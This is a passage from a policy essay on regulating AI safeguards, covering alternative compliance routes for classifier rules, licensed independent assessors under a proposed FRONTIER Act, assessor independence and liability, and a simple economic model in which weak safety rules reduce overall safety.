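A regulator that wants to keep the classifier rule can add a formal route for other designs. Exemptions gave nuclear operators something like this for fuel clad in M5, but each operator had to ask separately. A better route might have four steps:

1. The regulator measures how much protection the required classifier gives and publishes the result.
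2. A developer with a different design takes the same test.
3. The regulator decides by a fixed date and gives its reasons.
4. If it accepts the design, it adds it to the rule, so the next developer doesn't have to ask.

The first step gives developers a definite level to match, which has to stay separate from the leading product. Comparing every applicant with the best classifier on sale would let the market leader make the test harder for its rivals each time it improved its own product. If the regulator instead used the last design it accepted, small losses could add up from one design to the next, as they can when medical devices are cleared by comparison with earlier ones.

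This route costs the regulator less than rewriting the whole rule, but it puts much of the expense on the first company to propose a new kind of safeguard. Later companies benefit without paying, so each company has a reason to wait for another to apply. The regulator could reduce this problem by paying for the first test.

### Keeping one product aside

Machine learning researchers commonly test a model on examples they left out of its training. Officials could test a rule similarly. If five products were available, they could base the rule on four, then apply it to the fifth, whose safety they had examined separately. If the rule barred a safe product or admitted an unsafe one, they would revise it before it took effect.

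Testing a rule on one extra product is a weak check. If the rule gets 20% of designs wrong, one randomly chosen product has only a 20% chance of exposing the fault, while five have a 67% chance. Officials could improve the odds by reserving the most unusual product they can find for the test. Once they have revised the rule to fit that product, they need a different product for the next test.

One cooperative company could supply some of the comparisons that a regulator with a single product lacks, so officials don't have to wait for five. CAISI's testing agreements already allow developers to hand over versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testing a model with its classifier on and then off would measure what the classifier contributes. Letting testers retrain a copy would indicate how much keeping the weights closed contributes. But the company's engineers can only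 switch off features they built, so the regulator would still learn nothing about safeguards the company never tried.

### Independent assessors

Several American proposals would have outsiders run these tests. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The voluntary September accord between the White House and six companies also calls for outside auditors. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A Senate draft would go further and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

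The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed scheme. An organisation applying for an assessor's licence must submit a plan that lists its tests and explains how it will keep them up to date. The under secretary can license it only if it is independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan is adequate. Each very large developer then hires an assessor, which reports at least every six months to the company and the government at the same time. The company has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the assessor then has seven days to judge whether the proposed fixes are enough.

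The plan resembles the model Fathom promotes, in which a government sets the desired outcomes and licensed assessors write the technical criteria. This could prevent one supplier's tests from becoming the only standard. For the misuse limit, one assessor might focus on prompting and another on retraining. Under the bill, an assessor also loses its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

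OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on it after the House sent it to committees on 23 July. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What assessors need

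The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, supports outside assessment only under certain conditions. CDT (2025) recommended that assessors' independence and scope match the purpose of the assessment, and that assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. Under the misuse limit, for example, an assessor should report the attackers' budget and whether testers could retrain the model, because a "pass" alone would omit both. A narrow question makes it easier to hold a company to account, but CDT warned against pursuing it at the expense of broader inquiry.

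CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cited a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Independence is also hard to secure when companies choose their assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to provide accreditation and funding. Many assessors are small and could come to depend on the companies they examine, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, adds that evaluators may soften a report in the hope of getting a job at the company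 or access to its next model. A rule against owning shares in the company would not remove either motive.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the September accord doesn't define who counts as a qualified or independent assessor. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave this gap, so two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

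### Would a few assessors bring the problem back?

The Orange Book's evaluators developed habits that outlasted the book, and AI assessors may do the same. Under the FRONTIER Act, only very large developers would have to hire a licensed assessor, so assessors would get most of their experience from a handful of companies. If those companies all relied on closed weights and classifiers, assessors would build their tests and training around those safeguards and come to see them as part of a normal safety plan.

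Having several assessors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. Three assessors working independently would all miss it 0.8% of the time. Three who learned on the same models and use the same tests could all miss it nearly 20% of the time, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it is.

The bill's liability rules could make assessors more alike. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. An assessor that followed all its obligations and the government's guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of such misconduct. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since one catastrophe could bankrupt a small firm. But it also gives assessors a strong reason to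 follow official recommendations even when an unusual model needs a different test.

Other parts of the bill, however, would make a first calibration easier to revise. The under secretary could order another assessment to reproduce a finding, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of assessors, their independence and any barriers to new ones. Those reports could also cover how varied the assessors' methods are, though the bill doesn't require it. Officials could also test whether each assessor finds flaws planted in models from outside the largest companies, including open-weight models.

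The companies may also influence what assessors look for. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord's six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. If outside assessors adopt those practices as their criteria, they will be applying standards set by a handful of leading developers.

### The case against flexible rules

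An inspector can check for a classifier in an afternoon, while checking compliance with the misuse limit takes skilled testers, secret tasks and a lot of statistics. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles cost more to enforce than detailed rules and give developers less certainty. A regulator with few staff may therefore get better compliance from a crude rule than from a principle, at least for a while.

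Flexible rules can also favour large companies. Suppose a safety case costs $3 million in lawyers, engineers and outside tests, while a ready-made classifier costs $300,000. A small developer with an ordinary design would rather buy the classifier and be sure of complying. Reviews of drug-eluting stents became much shorter after the FDA issued written guidance, which suggests that later companies benefit from detailed requirements.

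A regulator can accept any classifier that meets a published specification and let developers without one take the misuse test instead. This makes compliance easy for ordinary products and still lets unusual ones qualify. But developers may all choose to meet the specification, which would leave assessors with no practice in running the misuse test.

Some critics mainly fear that companies given this freedom will do less. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations asked Congress to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Their objection applies most to rules that let each developer choose its own goal. It applies less to the misuse limit, because the government sets the number and the developer chooses only how to meet it, though a developer could still look for testers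 who don't try very hard.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A weak standard may even be worse than none. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The developer then chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and the specialist adds its own investment. The two companies share the revenue under a deal made in advance. The analysis assumes that both maximise profit and that penalties are strict enough to ensure compliance.

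A simplified version with invented numbers leaves out performance and splits revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in $10 million, or $5 million for each company, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*²/2 million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds five units, because any more safety would cost it more than its share of the added revenue.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
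|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | $37.5m | $37.5m |
| Specialist's product must reach 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | $40m | $8m |
| Each company must add 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | $42m | $42m |

In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must bring the product up to eight units, so it spends nothing on safety. The product is less safe than it would have been without the rule. In the third row, both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Neither would add six units voluntarily, because it could save money by cutting back while the other kept its promise. Laufer and colleagues also find, in their fuller model, that weak rules on specialists alone can reduce safety and that well-placed rules on both developers and specialists can benefit everyone they cover.

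The model is not based on data, and a real developer might worry about its reputation or sell to many specialists with different needs. But the model points to a danger in the rewritten rule. If the 5% limit covered only companies that build products on other developers' models, those developers might leave the protection to these companies. A limit taken from the first product can also become weak without anyone changing it. If ordinary practice improves until testers complete only 1% of the tasks, a 5% limit that once took effort to meet will require less than companies would do anyway. The model predicts that a rule on specialists alone can backfire when it is this weak.
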